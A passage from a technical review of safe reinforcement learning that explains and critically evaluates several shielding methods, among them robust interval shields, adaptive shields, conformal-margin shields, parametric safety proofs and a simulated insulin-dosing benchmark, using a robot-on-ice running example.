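Suppose the robot can now recognise the floor and has recorded 200 fast steps on ice, with ten falls, and 200 on rubber mats, with none. With δ = 0.001, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a fall is 0.014 to 0.12 on ice and 0 to 0.037 on mats. If the limit is 0.01 per step, a robust shield blocks fast driving on both floors. The data show that fast driving is too dangerous on ice, where the whole interval is above the limit, but it may be safe on mats, where the interval contains the limit.

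If mats account for 1% of the robot's fast steps, the robot needs about 76,000 fast steps to collect 757 on mats. Once the shield blocks fast driving on mats, the robot collects no more data about it. Brorholt and colleagues found that a conservative shield can keep an agent away from large parts of its environment in this way, even where all actions are safe.

Showing that an action is within the risk limit also takes a lot of data when its true risk is close to that limit. If the operator allows a 5% chance of a fall per 20-step episode, slow driving on ice is acceptable, because its true risk is 3.9%. To show this with the same confidence, the robot typically needs more than 80,000 slow steps on ice, which takes over 40,000 episodes if ice occurs in one episode in ten.

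Sharing data between similar states can reduce the amount needed. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) estimates a state's behaviour from observations in neighbouring states. Its margin of error has one part that shrinks as more nearby data arrive and another, Lλ, that allows for real differences between neighbours, where λ is the maximum distance to a neighbour and L is the maximum rate at which behaviour can change with distance. If there are no data nearby, the margin is infinite. The method would help where friction varies smoothly. At the sharp edge of an icy patch, however, L would have to be very large, and observations in one state would then be of little use for estimating the behaviour of its neighbours.

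### Robust shielding: sample first, then train

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the violation-budget method to intervals. They proceed in three steps:

1. Draw samples of every action in every state from a simulator, and turn the counts into Clopper-Pearson intervals.
2. Calculate the lowest harm probability that the agent can achieve from each state under the worst probabilities in the intervals.
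3. Train the agent with a shield that keeps its expected budget after each step within its current budget, again under the worst probabilities.

In the example of the robot on ice, uncertainty makes the shield more restrictive. With a limit of 10% and exact probabilities, the shield allows one fast step followed by slow driving. Suppose the estimated upper bounds on the fall probability are 0.06 for a fast step and 0.003 for a slow one. After a fast step, the remaining budget is (0.10 − 0.06)/0.94, or 4.3%, but 19 slow steps could carry a risk of 5.5%, so the shield blocks the fast step. If more data lower the bounds to 0.052 and 0.0022, the remaining budget is 5.1% and the slow steps carry a risk of at most 4.1%, so the shield allows the fast step.

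#### What the proofs guarantee

The soundness proof shows that every policy that obeys the shield stays within the harm limit for every transition model in the intervals. The intervals contain the true model with the chosen confidence, and when they do, the limit also holds in the real environment, during and after training. As with known probabilities, the agent always has a permitted way to continue.

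A second result, based on mixing two policies, bounds how much reward the agent loses. Suppose errors in the model could push the risk of the best safe policy two percentage points above the limit, while a cautious backup policy stays five points below it even in the worst case. If the agent follows the backup in two episodes out of seven, the worst-case risk equals the limit, and the agent loses reward only in those episodes. The agent needs the backup in a smaller share of episodes as the intervals shrink.

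The size of this loss is harder to determine. Without discounting, the bound multiplies the model error by the expected length of a run. For ten states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, the general estimate of that length is 10/0.1¹⁰, or 100 billion steps. The result therefore shows that the loss disappears with enough data, but not how much data is needed in practice.

#### Transitions nobody has seen

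No number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows either the graph, meaning which transitions can occur but not how often, or a minimum probability that every possible transition has. In the second case, if the lower ends of the probability intervals for the observed next states add up to more than 1 minus this minimum, the remaining probability is too small for another transition.

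The probability of a fall during slow driving on a dry floor is 0.0002, so the minimum would have to be no higher than that. With δ = 0.001, ruling out another transition this rare takes about 38,000 tries of the same action in the same state.

#### Tests against point estimates

The tests used two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pac-Man game with one ghost. Each shield used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action, with an overall confidence of 95%. For comparison, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built shields from observed frequencies and from the true probabilities.

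With small and moderate samples, the shields based on frequencies often missed the required safety level, although their agents often earned high rewards. The robust shields met that level whenever the program could compute one. Their agents earned less with small samples, but their rewards approached those of agents with a fully known model as the samples grew. In a version of Pac-Man where the player sometimes moves in the wrong direction, the program could not compute a robust shield from the smallest samples, because the intervals were so wide that even the safest behaviour might have exceeded the 50% limit.

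The tests show convincingly that the frequency-based shields fail, but they are too small to confirm that a shield meets a strict limit. Each evaluation consisted of 15 episodes, and the results are averages over three training runs. One of the bomb tasks allowed violations in 1% of episodes. A shield that actually allowed 3% would get through all 45 episodes without a violation about a quarter of the time. The evidence that a shield meets limits this low therefore comes from the proof.

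The sampling step is also difficult outside a simulator. The Pac-Man shield has only 4,624 states because it ignores the coins, but sampling each state 20,000 times would still take more than 90 million trials per action, many of them starting next to the ghost. A physical robot would have to start at the edge of the stairs thousands of times to estimate how often it falls.

### Adaptive shielding: learning while acting

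Brorholt and colleagues have no separate sampling step. Their agent can restart only from its initial state and collects data as it learns. The program repeats a loop:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from all transitions recorded so far.
2. Compute a shield from the estimate.
3. Let the agent learn for 1,000 episodes under this shield, recording every transition.

The shield allows an action if the agent can still keep the probability of harm over the next 100 steps at or below 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. It does not track risks already taken, so it shares the weakness that Heck and colleagues measured in such shields.

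#### Robust or optimistic

A shield can use either end of an estimated probability interval. Suppose an action leads to harm with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses 10% and allows it, so the agent can try it and learn more. The optimistic shield allows almost every action at first, and protects the agent only from dangers it has already experienced.

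Under the robust reading, extremely cautious risk estimates can make the shield very permissive at the start. Without data, the worst-case risk is close to 1 for almost any action that could lead to harm. No action then meets the 5% limit, and because all of them look about equally bad, the fallback rule can allow nearly all of them. In the experiments, the shield relied mainly on this rule during the first 1,000 episodes.

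Most of the experiments used intervals that narrow faster than Hoeffding's but have no guarantee. In the simplest case, k falls in N tries give an interval from k/(N + 10) to (k + 10)/(N + 10). For ten falls in 200 tries, this is 0.048 to 0.095, much narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.014 to 0.12. The width shrinks as 1/N, while the random error in a frequency shrinks only as 1/√N. With 20,000 tries and a true probability of 0.05, the interval is only about a third as wide as the standard error, so it will usually miss the true probability. Intervals with a guarantee were sometimes still too wide to be useful at the end of training.

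#### Exploring outside the shield

The agent ignores the shield on 5% of steps and picks any action at random, so that the shield keeps getting new data. Without these random steps, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had approved one route. In two of the five test environments, it then missed better routes.

This exploration increases the risk of falls during training. If the robot ignores its shield on 5% of steps on ice and picks a speed at random, it drives fast on 2.5% of steps, and its chance of a fall in 20 steps rises from 3.9% to 6.2%. This increase may be unacceptable where harm is irreversible.

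#### Results in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times. In three environments, the agent's chance of slipping depends on its position, which is part of the state, so the shield learns these local probabilities.

The adaptive shield helped most in two environments. In crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. In gravity, it visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes in crossroads and 99.2% in gravity, despite a strong penalty for harm. The adaptive shield reduced these rates to 0% and about 4%. The average reward in gravity was 30.4 without a shield, 19.9 with a shield computed from the true probabilities, and 8.3 with the adaptive shield. About half of the reward lost with the adaptive shield was therefore due to not knowing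 the true probabilities.

The results are less favourable in the third case, the aircraft environment, where the agent has to avoid another plane that changes altitude at random. With the robust shield, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe, above the 5% threshold. The agent was slightly less safe than with a shield computed from the true probabilities, and the robust shield mostly used its fallback rule.

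The proposed explanation is that the agent first finds a mediocre route and uses it often, which narrows the intervals along it. The route then looks safer than the alternatives, and the shield later forces the agent to stay on it. A route with a true risk of 1% that the agent has tried only 20 times looks worse than a familiar one with a risk of 8%. An optimistic shield would let the agent try more alternatives, so a robust estimate did not lead to a safer policy in this environment.

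Updating the shield more often did not consistently help. With updates every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 8.3% to 12.9% in the aircraft environment but fell from 3.9% to 0% in the gravity environment. The average reward in the gravity environment also became negative.

#### How far the shield looks ahead

The lookahead, the number of future steps in the shield's calculation, made a large difference:

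| Lookahead (steps) | Unsafe, crossroads | Unsafe, gravity | Reward, gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

At the crossroads, each road is 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the agent take the dangerous road, and the result was the same as without a shield. If every step were equally dangerous, a lookahead of 12 steps would have given an estimated risk of about 6%, which is above the threshold. The danger therefore seems to lie mostly towards the end of the road, which a short lookahead does not reach.

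A longer lookahead also magnifies uncertainty. After 2,000 steps without a fall, the upper end of the interval for the robot's risk of falling is 0.0038 per step. This allows for a risk of 7.3% over 20 steps and 32% over 100 steps, even if the true risk is zero. A designer who extends the lookahead must collect more data or accept that the shield will block more safe actions. In the aircraft environment, the lookahead made little difference because episodes end after 20 steps.

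### Learning from a fixed dataset

In a hospital or a chemical plant, an agent may not be allowed to experiment at all. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses Hoeffding intervals and a known graph to compute a shield from records of an existing policy, the baseline. The shield then restricts a method that improves the baseline.

Without a shield, if an action appears too rarely in the data for a given state, the new policy chooses it as often as the baseline did. This protects the agent from relying on poor estimates, but it also preserves any dangerous behavior in the baseline. The shielded version first removes from the baseline the actions that exceed the risk limit and divides their probability equally among the permitted ones. It then improves the policy using only permitted actions.

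Tests of the method used four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs per experiment. Shielding helped most when data were scarce, and it improved the worst runs more than the average. In a Pac-Man task with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the shield earned more reward than the average run without it. On a simulated frozen lake with holes, agents trained on small datasets failed to reach the goal with or without the shield, but those with it avoided the holes, while those without it took unsafe actions.

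These gains probably come more from ranking actions by worst-case risk than from the formal guarantee. The frozen lake has 64 states, four actions and up to three outcomes for each, so the error probability of 10% has to cover up to 768 transitions. After 100 tries of an action, Hoeffding's margin is still 0.22, wider than the risk limit of 0.2. With small datasets, the shield must often fall back on the actions closest to the limit, and the guarantee applies only if this never happens.

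More data can also make the baseline perform worse under the shield. The shield sets a fixed limit on worst-case risk, so when the intervals are wide, it allows only actions whose true risk is well below the limit. As more data narrow the intervals, it also allows actions whose true risk is just below the limit. In some of the tests, the shielded baseline therefore earned less with larger datasets.

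### Hidden and changing contexts

All three methods need a finite model for the shield and assume that its transition probabilities stay the same. The intervals cover error from having too few samples, but not error from a context that is missing from the state.

If the robot without an ice sensor records its first fast step in each of 20,000 episodes, it falls about 118 times. With δ = 0.001, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.0043 to 0.0079. This interval contains the average fall probability of 0.0059 and lies below the limit of 0.01, so the robust shield allows fast driving on every floor. The true probability on ice is 0.05, far outside the interval, and more data would only narrow the interval around the average.

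A change in the environment causes a similar error. Suppose the robot has recorded 20,000 fast steps on a dry floor, with 20 falls, and the floor then freezes permanently. If the shield keeps adding new steps to the old counts, the upper end of the interval reaches 0.01 only after about 3,300 steps on ice, by which time the robot has fallen more than 160 times.

A designer who knows which floors may occur can instead choose intervals wide enough to cover all of them: 0.001 to 0.05 for a fast step and 0.0002 to 0.002 for a slow one. A robust shield then treats every floor as icy, and the robot always drives slowly. This is safe, but the robot loses nearly half its reward. The intervals do not narrow even after 20 steps without a slip, because the shield does not use the robot's recent experience.

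## Shields that infer hidden dynamics while they run

How quickly a robot slows when it brakes depends on friction, so a few seconds of driving can reveal a lot about the floor. A shield can use this recent experience to predict what the next action will do. It needs a model that adapts to the current context during an episode, and a margin for the model's errors.

### Function encoders

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues built such a shield for their constrained hidden-parameter MDP. Its model, a function encoder, predicts the next state as a weighted sum:

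predicted s′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a)

The basis functions, g₁ to gₖ, are neural networks. As in the hidden-parameter model of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, only the coefficients, b₁ to bₖ, depend on the context.

Training uses 1,000 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps each, with physical parameters that vary between episodes. It repeatedly finds the coefficients that best fit the data for each set of parameters, then adjusts the networks to reduce the remaining error. After training, the networks stay fixed, and only the coefficients are refitted to recent transitions while the agent runs. The refit uses least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared prediction errors. This is fast because the exact solution only requires inverting a k × k matrix.

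For example, suppose a robot braking fully on a dry floor loses 0.69 metres per second of speed in a tenth of a second, and the model's single basis function gives this value. On an unfamiliar floor, the robot loses 0.11, 0.09 and 0.10 metres per second in three such intervals. The least-squares coefficient is 0.10/0.69, or about 0.145, so friction is about a seventh of its dry value. The model now predicts that the robot needs 2 metres to stop from a speed of 2 metres per second, instead of 0.3 metres.

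The estimate depends on what the robot has done recently. If it has only driven at a steady speed, its transitions contain little information about braking, so the fitted coefficients may predict braking badly.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues tested the predictions on episodes with parameters outside the training range. The function encoder was about as accurate as networks that received the true parameters as input, and more stable than a transformer that inferred the parameters from the same kind of data.

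### How the shield chooses an action

In the main tests, a state is unsafe if the robot is within a distance d of an obstacle. At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It checks the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the robot is too far away to reach the obstacle in one step, the policy acts freely.
2. Otherwise, it draws several candidate actions from the policy (5 to 50 in the tests).
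3. It predicts the next state for each candidate with the function encoder.
4. It calculates a safety score, which is the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle minus d and minus an error margin of 2Γ. A candidate passes if its score is positive.
5. It picks at random among the highest-scoring candidates that pass. If none passes, it takes the candidate with the highest score.

Γ bounds the error of the predicted state. The shield subtracts it twice because the robot and the obstacle may each be up to Γ away from its predicted position, toward the other.

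The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors build up over longer horizons. This is a serious weakness for systems with momentum. A robot approaching a staircase on ice at 2 metres per second moves 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second but needs 2 metres to stop. If each step lasts a tenth of a second and the safety margin is small, a shield that looks one step ahead still finds a safe next state when the stairs are half a metre away, although the robot can no longer avoid them. This happens even if the shield estimates friction correctly, because it never calculates the stopping distance.

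### Conformal margins

The shield sets Γ by conformal prediction, a way to turn past errors into a margin for the next one. For t past errors and a permitted miss rate δ, the margin is:

Γ = the ⌈(t + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest past error

The brackets mean rounding up. With 100 past errors and δ = 0.02, the value used in the tests, Γ is the 99th smallest error. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, the next error is equally likely to have any of the 101 possible ranks. It therefore exceeds Γ with probability at most 2/101, just under 2%. The argument doesn't require an accurate model, because a poor model has large errors and so gets a wide margin.

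Errors made while driving are not exchangeable, since each state depends on the one before and the robot keeps moving into new situations. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues therefore use adaptive conformal prediction, which keeps adjusting the margin. A simple version changes the working miss rate δₜ after every step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + η · (δ − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't, and η is a small step size. A miss lowers δₜ, which widens the next margin. Adding up the changes over T steps gives:

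share of misses = δ + (δ₁ − δ_T₊₁)/(η · T)

The working rate can't move far outside 0 to 1, because the margin becomes infinite at 0 and falls to zero at 1. The last term therefore shrinks as T grows, and the share of misses approaches δ.

This result covers only the average over time. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a miss rate of 2% allows 20 misses. If the robot spends 20 of those steps on an icy patch, the margin can be too small on all 20 and still meet its target. Similarly, if 10% of the data used to set the margin came from icy floors and the rest from dry ones, an overall miss rate of 2% could mean 20% on ice and none on dry floors.

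Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues reduce the second problem by collecting a new set of errors in each episode, so that errors on dry floors don't mask those on ice if the floor stays the same throughout the episode. However, the shield applies no margin during the first 100 steps of an episode, and a robot that drives fast on ice will almost certainly have fallen by then.

Misses may also be more common when the shield depends on the prediction. In the task where the point robot drives in a circle, the shield had to check actions on about 7% of steps. If the 2% of steps with misses were all among these, the margin would be too small on 28% of the steps where it mattered. Choosing the candidate action with the highest predicted safety makes this more likely, because it favours actions whose risk the model underestimates.

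### What the bound guarantees

The main theorem limits the average cost per step, which here is the share of steps that end in an unsafe state:

average cost per step ≤ δ + e · (1 − δ)

The number e is the long-run share of steps on which no action passes the margin. The proof assumes that harm is certain on those steps. On all other steps, the shield can choose an action that passes, and harm then requires a prediction error larger than the margin, which has a probability of at most δ.

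The theorem assumes that the miss probability is at most δ at every step, which is more than adaptive conformal prediction provides. A nearly identical bound holds without this assumption. Harm requires either a miss or a step where no action passes, so the long-run average cost is at most δ + e. Neither version limits the risk at a particular place or time.

The bound is also loose. With δ = 0.02 and e = 0, it allows 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If no action passes on 5% of steps (e = 0.05), it allows 69. The designer doesn't know e in advance, and it depends on the context. On ice, for example, the robot has less control over where it goes, and larger prediction errors widen the margin, so fewer actions pass. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing e = 0 would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

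### Tests on simulated robots

The tests used a simple point robot and a car in four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing an object and driving in a circle. In each training episode, the simulator multiplied gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. In the final tests, the factors were either between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and all tasks except driving in a circle had two extra hazards. Six competing algorithms received the true factors as input, whereas the shielded agent had to infer them.

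Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues combined the shield with a training penalty that discourages actions with a high expected future cost. Outside the training range, this combination consistently achieved high rewards with low cost rates. Some competing methods had equally low cost rates but much lower rewards.

The cost rates at the end of training are less consistent. The table compares RCPO, a Lagrangian method, on its own and with the shield and the penalty added. The ranges cover shields with 5, 10, 20 and 50 candidate actions.

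| Robot and task | RCPO alone | With shield and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 2.50% | 1.96–2.34% |
| Point, button | 1.69% | 1.58–2.43% |
| Point, push | 0.63% | 0.51–0.90% |
| Point, circle | 2.47% | 1.38–2.16% |
| Car, goal | 2.23% | 1.84–2.65% |
| Car, button | 1.89% | 1.52–1.99% |
| Car, push | 0.60% | 0.50–0.86% |
| Car, circle | 1.58% | 1.28–1.88% |

Only two of the eight tasks had a lower cost rate for every number of candidates. Each figure averages three training runs, and most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. In five tasks, RCPO alone already had a cost rate below 2%, the lowest rate the theorem can guarantee with the shield.

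Checking more candidates didn't reliably make the agent safer. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues blame prediction errors and the randomness of the sampling.

When the shield was combined with a Lagrangian version of PPO, the cost rate for the point robot in the circle task dropped from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%. But the Lagrangian penalty alone, at the same strength, reduced it to 2.2%, so the shield probably contributed little. When the car drove to a goal, the cost rate rose slightly with the shield, regardless of the number of candidates.

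Varying dynamics are difficult even for an agent that knows them. In a separate comparison with the point robot, six standard algorithms received the true parameters. When the parameters varied between episodes, total cost during training was 38.4, compared with 18.0 when they were fixed, and total return was about a third lower. Even a perfect estimate of the context would therefore not be enough if the policy had not learned to act in it.

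The shield adds little computation. It increased computing time per episode by 5% to 45% and had to check candidate actions on 7% to 29% of steps.

### Shields from parametric safety proofs

A designer can also prove in advance that a shield is safe for every value of an unknown parameter within certain bounds, then let measurements narrow the bounds while the agent runs. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, take this approach. Their main example is a train that must stop before a given point on the track, but the same rule works for a robot that approaches a staircase. The robot may accelerate only if its distance to the stairs is at least:

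vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

Here v is the current speed, A is the acceleration, T is the time until the next decision, and B is the rate at which the brakes can slow the robot. The first two terms give the distance the robot covers before it can decide again, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. If v = 1 metre per second, A = 0.5 metres per second squared and T = 1 second, the robot needs 2.4 metres on ice, where B is about 1, and 1.4 metres on a dry floor, where B is about 6.9. This rule includes the whole stopping distance, unlike a shield that looks only one step ahead.

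If the type of floor is unknown, the shield starts with the lowest plausible value of B, so it requires a distance of 2.4 metres. This distance shrinks as measurements raise the lower bound on B.

#### What the designer has to prove

The designer writes down equations of motion with symbols for the unknown quantities, a rule for permitted actions, and an invariant. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted action preserves. For the robot, it is that full braking would still stop it before the stairs. The designer then has to prove the following:

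- The invariant implies that the present state is safe.
- It still holds after any permitted action and any movement that the equations allow before the next decision.
- At least one permitted action always exists.
- Tighter bounds never turn a state that counts as safe into one that counts as unsafe.
- Every formula that turns measurements into bounds is valid.

A computer can decide all of these automatically if the unknowns are plain numbers and the equations have polynomial solutions. For harder problems, an expert may have to complete some proofs by hand in KeYmaera X, a program that checks each step. The proofs treat the bounds as symbols, so when the bounds change, the shield inserts the latest values into its rule and nobody has to repeat the proofs.

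#### A budget for statistical error

Measurements contain noise, so a bound calculated from them can be wrong. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average of n independent measurements gives a lower bound that fails with probability ε:

lower bound = average − σ · z/√n

The number z depends on ε and is 5.6 for ε = 10⁻⁸. Suppose the robot measures its braking rate on a dry floor with σ = 0.2. A single measurement of 6.9 gives a lower bound of 5.8, which reduces the required distance from 2.4 metres to just over 1.4. With 100 measurements, the margin shrinks from 1.1 to 0.11.

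Every update to a bound uses up part of a fixed safety budget. With a total budget of 10⁻⁶, the agent can make 100 updates at 10⁻⁸ each, and the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 10⁻⁶. Once the budget runs out, the bounds stop changing and the shield continues to work. The agent can learn when an update is worth the budget it uses.

Two restrictions prevent the agent from choosing convenient evidence. It must decide which measurements to combine without seeing their values, and it can't reuse a measurement in a later decision. Without the first restriction, an agent could take 100 measurements, each with a 1% chance of giving a wrong bound, and keep the most favourable bound, which would be wrong 63% of the time.

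Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the safety budget, however long the agent runs and whether or not it is still learning. This guarantee is much stronger than a 2% limit on the share of unsafe steps, but it holds only if the designer's equations and noise model are correct.

The proof can fail when the floor changes. If the designer models the braking rate as a constant and the robot drives from a dry floor onto ice, the lower bound from the dry floor is too high, and the shield permits acceleration 1.4 metres from the stairs. Later measurements don't correct the bound, because the program replaces a bound only with a tighter one.

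Feng and colleagues' method can also treat an unknown, such as the slope of a railway track, as a function of position if the designer knows how quickly it can change. The farther the train moves from where it took a measurement, the less that measurement counts. Like estimates based on neighbouring states, this is of little use at the edge of an icy patch, where grip changes abruptly.

Feng and colleagues use four case studies to demonstrate that the shields are safe and can handle kinds of uncertainty that earlier methods couldn't represent. In one, a train learns to drive on a fixed circuit.

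### A benchmark with diabetes patients

Nobody can write exact equations for how a particular patient will respond to insulin. Kwon, Lamp and Feng used their diabetes simulator to test whether policies safe for one patient are also safe for others, and whether a shield that adapts to each patient can help.

The simulator has ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults. It can simulate each of them with type 1 diabetes, in which the body produces no insulin, or type 2, in which it responds weakly to insulin. Patients with type 1 have an insulin pump, and those with type 2 may have one. Every five minutes, the agent can recommend a dose of insulin, a meal, both or neither.

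Kwon, Lamp and Feng trained eight algorithms for constrained MDPs on one patient from each age group, with a separate policy for each age group and type of treatment. They then tested the policies for seven simulated days on the nine other patients in each group. The table gives the average share of time that blood glucose stayed in the safe range, 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL):

| Algorithm | Training patients | New patients | Change (points) |
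|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

PCPO had not learned the task, so its result is weak evidence about new patients. The other seven algorithms each lost 8 to 13 percentage points, although they enforce their constraints in quite different ways. A clinical risk index that gives extra weight to low glucose also worsened for all seven.

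Kwon, Lamp and Feng made the experiment deliberately hard by training on only one patient per group, to imitate a shortage of patient data. They didn't test policies trained on several patients. The results therefore show that meeting a constraint for one patient doesn't ensure safety for others, but they don't show how much of this safety gap would remain with more varied training.

#### Predicting glucose two hours ahead

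The shield uses a method related to the function encoder. Its basis functions are predicted glucose curves for the next two hours, and least squares fits their weights to the patient's recent data. For each candidate combination of insulin and food, the shield predicts the glucose curve and penalises the combination if the curve drops below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. If glucose is below 60, the shield strongly favours a snack and discourages insulin. Between 60 and 80, it makes no predictions, because small errors in that range led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.

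The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. Suppose the probability that the model overestimates glucose by more than 10 at some point in the two hours is at most α. Kwon, Lamp and Feng prove that a permitted action then keeps glucose at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α.

Their own measurements suggest that this condition often fails. The model's root-mean-square error was 4.4 mg/dL in the main prediction test, and they chose a margin of about twice that, 10 mg/dL. But when they tested each patient group on unseen data, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1, and it exceeded the margin in five of the nine groups. Some of these errors are underestimates, which can't cause the shield to miss low glucose, but the margin is clearly too small for many of the children.

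Fitting the weights to each patient reduced the average error by only 1% to 10% compared with using fixed weights for each type of diabetes. The fixed weights had an advantage because they were averages over the test patients. Even so, the shield's benefit probably comes more from looking two hours ahead than from identifying the individual patient.

#### What the shield improved

The table shows how many percentage points the time in the safe range changed when Kwon, Lamp and Feng added the shield. The last column instead shows the change in glucose variability (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) for patients without pumps; an increase is worse.

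| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump | Variability, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 | −3.9 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 | −1.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 | −7.3 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 | +5.5 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

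The shield helped in almost every case, and for some algorithms it fully offset the loss. For type 2 patients with pumps, CPO and PPO-Lag kept glucose in range more than 90% of the time.

In patients without pumps, glucose varied more with the shield under three algorithms. Kwon, Lamp and Feng suggest that emergency snacks cause this by raising glucose abruptly. The event rates fit this explanation. With PPO-Lag, the shield lowered the rate of low-glucose events from 17.4% to 9.4% but raised the rate of high-glucose events from 0.3% to 1.8%. This is probably a good trade for a patient in danger of low glucose.

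Averages also hide differences between training runs. For type 2 patients with pumps, the shield lowered RCPO's average rate of low-glucose events from 11.5% to 10.2%, but the standard deviation over three runs rose from 4.3 to 14.1 percentage points. With a spread that large, at least one shielded run must have had a higher rate than every unshielded run.

A simpler shield with fixed rules reduced low glucose but often caused high glucose instead. In type 1 patients treated by PPO-Lag, it cut the rate of low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but raised that of high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2%. Time in the safe range fell by almost 6 points. The predictive shield reduced low-glucose events almost as much, to 4.0%, with only a small increase in high-glucose events.

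#### Poor policies and other limits

PCPO kept glucose in range less than half the time, with or without the shield. One reason the shield did not fix this is that it only considers the insulin doses that the policy rates highly. Another is that it makes unsafe actions less likely without forbidding them. It subtracts a fixed penalty, such as 5, from the logarithm of an unsafe action's probability, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the policy chooses an unsafe dose 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, this penalty reduces the probability of the unsafe dose to 5.7%. If the policy chooses the unsafe dose 99.9% of the time, the shielded policy still chooses it 87% of the time. Larger penalties, of 10 or 15, protect better against a policy that strongly favors unsafe doses.

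The predictions also take much more computation than those for the simulated robots. The tests took 33 to 41 times as long with the shield as without it, although the shield intervened in at most about a third of decisions. The slowdown matters less when decisions are five minutes apart than it would for a drone.

In the main tests, patients always followed recommendations that passed the simulator's safety checks. When they followed only half of them, PPO-Lag with the shield kept glucose in range 80.7% of the time, down from 84.4% under full compliance. The shield's benefit shrank slightly for PPO-Lag, from 5.6 to 5.0 percentage points, but fell from 9.2 to 2.9 points for CRPO. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Kwon, Lamp and Feng tried four penalty sizes for each algorithm and compliance level and reported the best result. They also warn that unannounced meals or acute stress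 could make the predictions wrong, since the patient's recent data may not show either.

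## Policies that adjust to a new context from experience

A policy can also adapt to a new situation by using its past experience there. In-context reinforcement learning does this with a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training. At each step, the network receives the present state and its history H in the current task: the states, actions, rewards and costs of all earlier steps, including those from earlier episodes. The network's actions change as H grows.

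In this literature, "context" means H, the record that the network reads. Elsewhere in this reference, it means c, a feature of the situation such as the condition of the floor. H contains evidence about c. If the transition probabilities are known for every value of c, Bayes' rule turns H into a belief about c, as it did with the robot's wheel slips.

The network learns a substitute for Bayes' rule by training on many tasks, so its implicit prior for a new task depends on the mix of contexts in training.

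### What learning from experience costs

Suppose the delivery robot stays on the same floor for ten deliveries of 20 steps each, and someone puts it back on its wheels after a fall. It can't detect ice or slips, so it drives fast until its first fall and slowly from the next delivery onwards. On ice, the probability of a fall in each delivery is:

| Behaviour on ice | Delivery 1 | Delivery 2 | Delivery 3 | Expected falls in ten deliveries |
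|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 64% | 64% | 64% | 6.4 |
| Fast until the first fall | 64% | 26% | 12% | 1.3 |
| Always slow | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0.4 |

Learning prevents about four fifths of the falls but doesn't make the first delivery safer. The fall rate averages 13% over ten deliveries, which meets a 15% limit on the average, but the rate on the first delivery is more than four times that limit.

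### A budget for every episode

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, therefore apply the limit to each episode separately. For K episodes in a task that the agent has not met before, they look for the policy that solves:

maximise E[G₁ + … + G_K] subject to E[Cₖ] ≤ d for every k

Here Gₖ is the return of episode k, Cₖ is its total cost and d is the budget.

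The standard Lagrangian method would need a separate multiplier for each episode. If some training runs have fewer episodes than others, the later multipliers get fewer updates, which makes training unstable. A single multiplier avoids this but over-penalises episodes that are already within budget. The proposed method, SCARED, uses one multiplier and counts only overspending:

L = E[G₁ + … + G_K] − λ · Σ max(0, E[Cₖ] − d)

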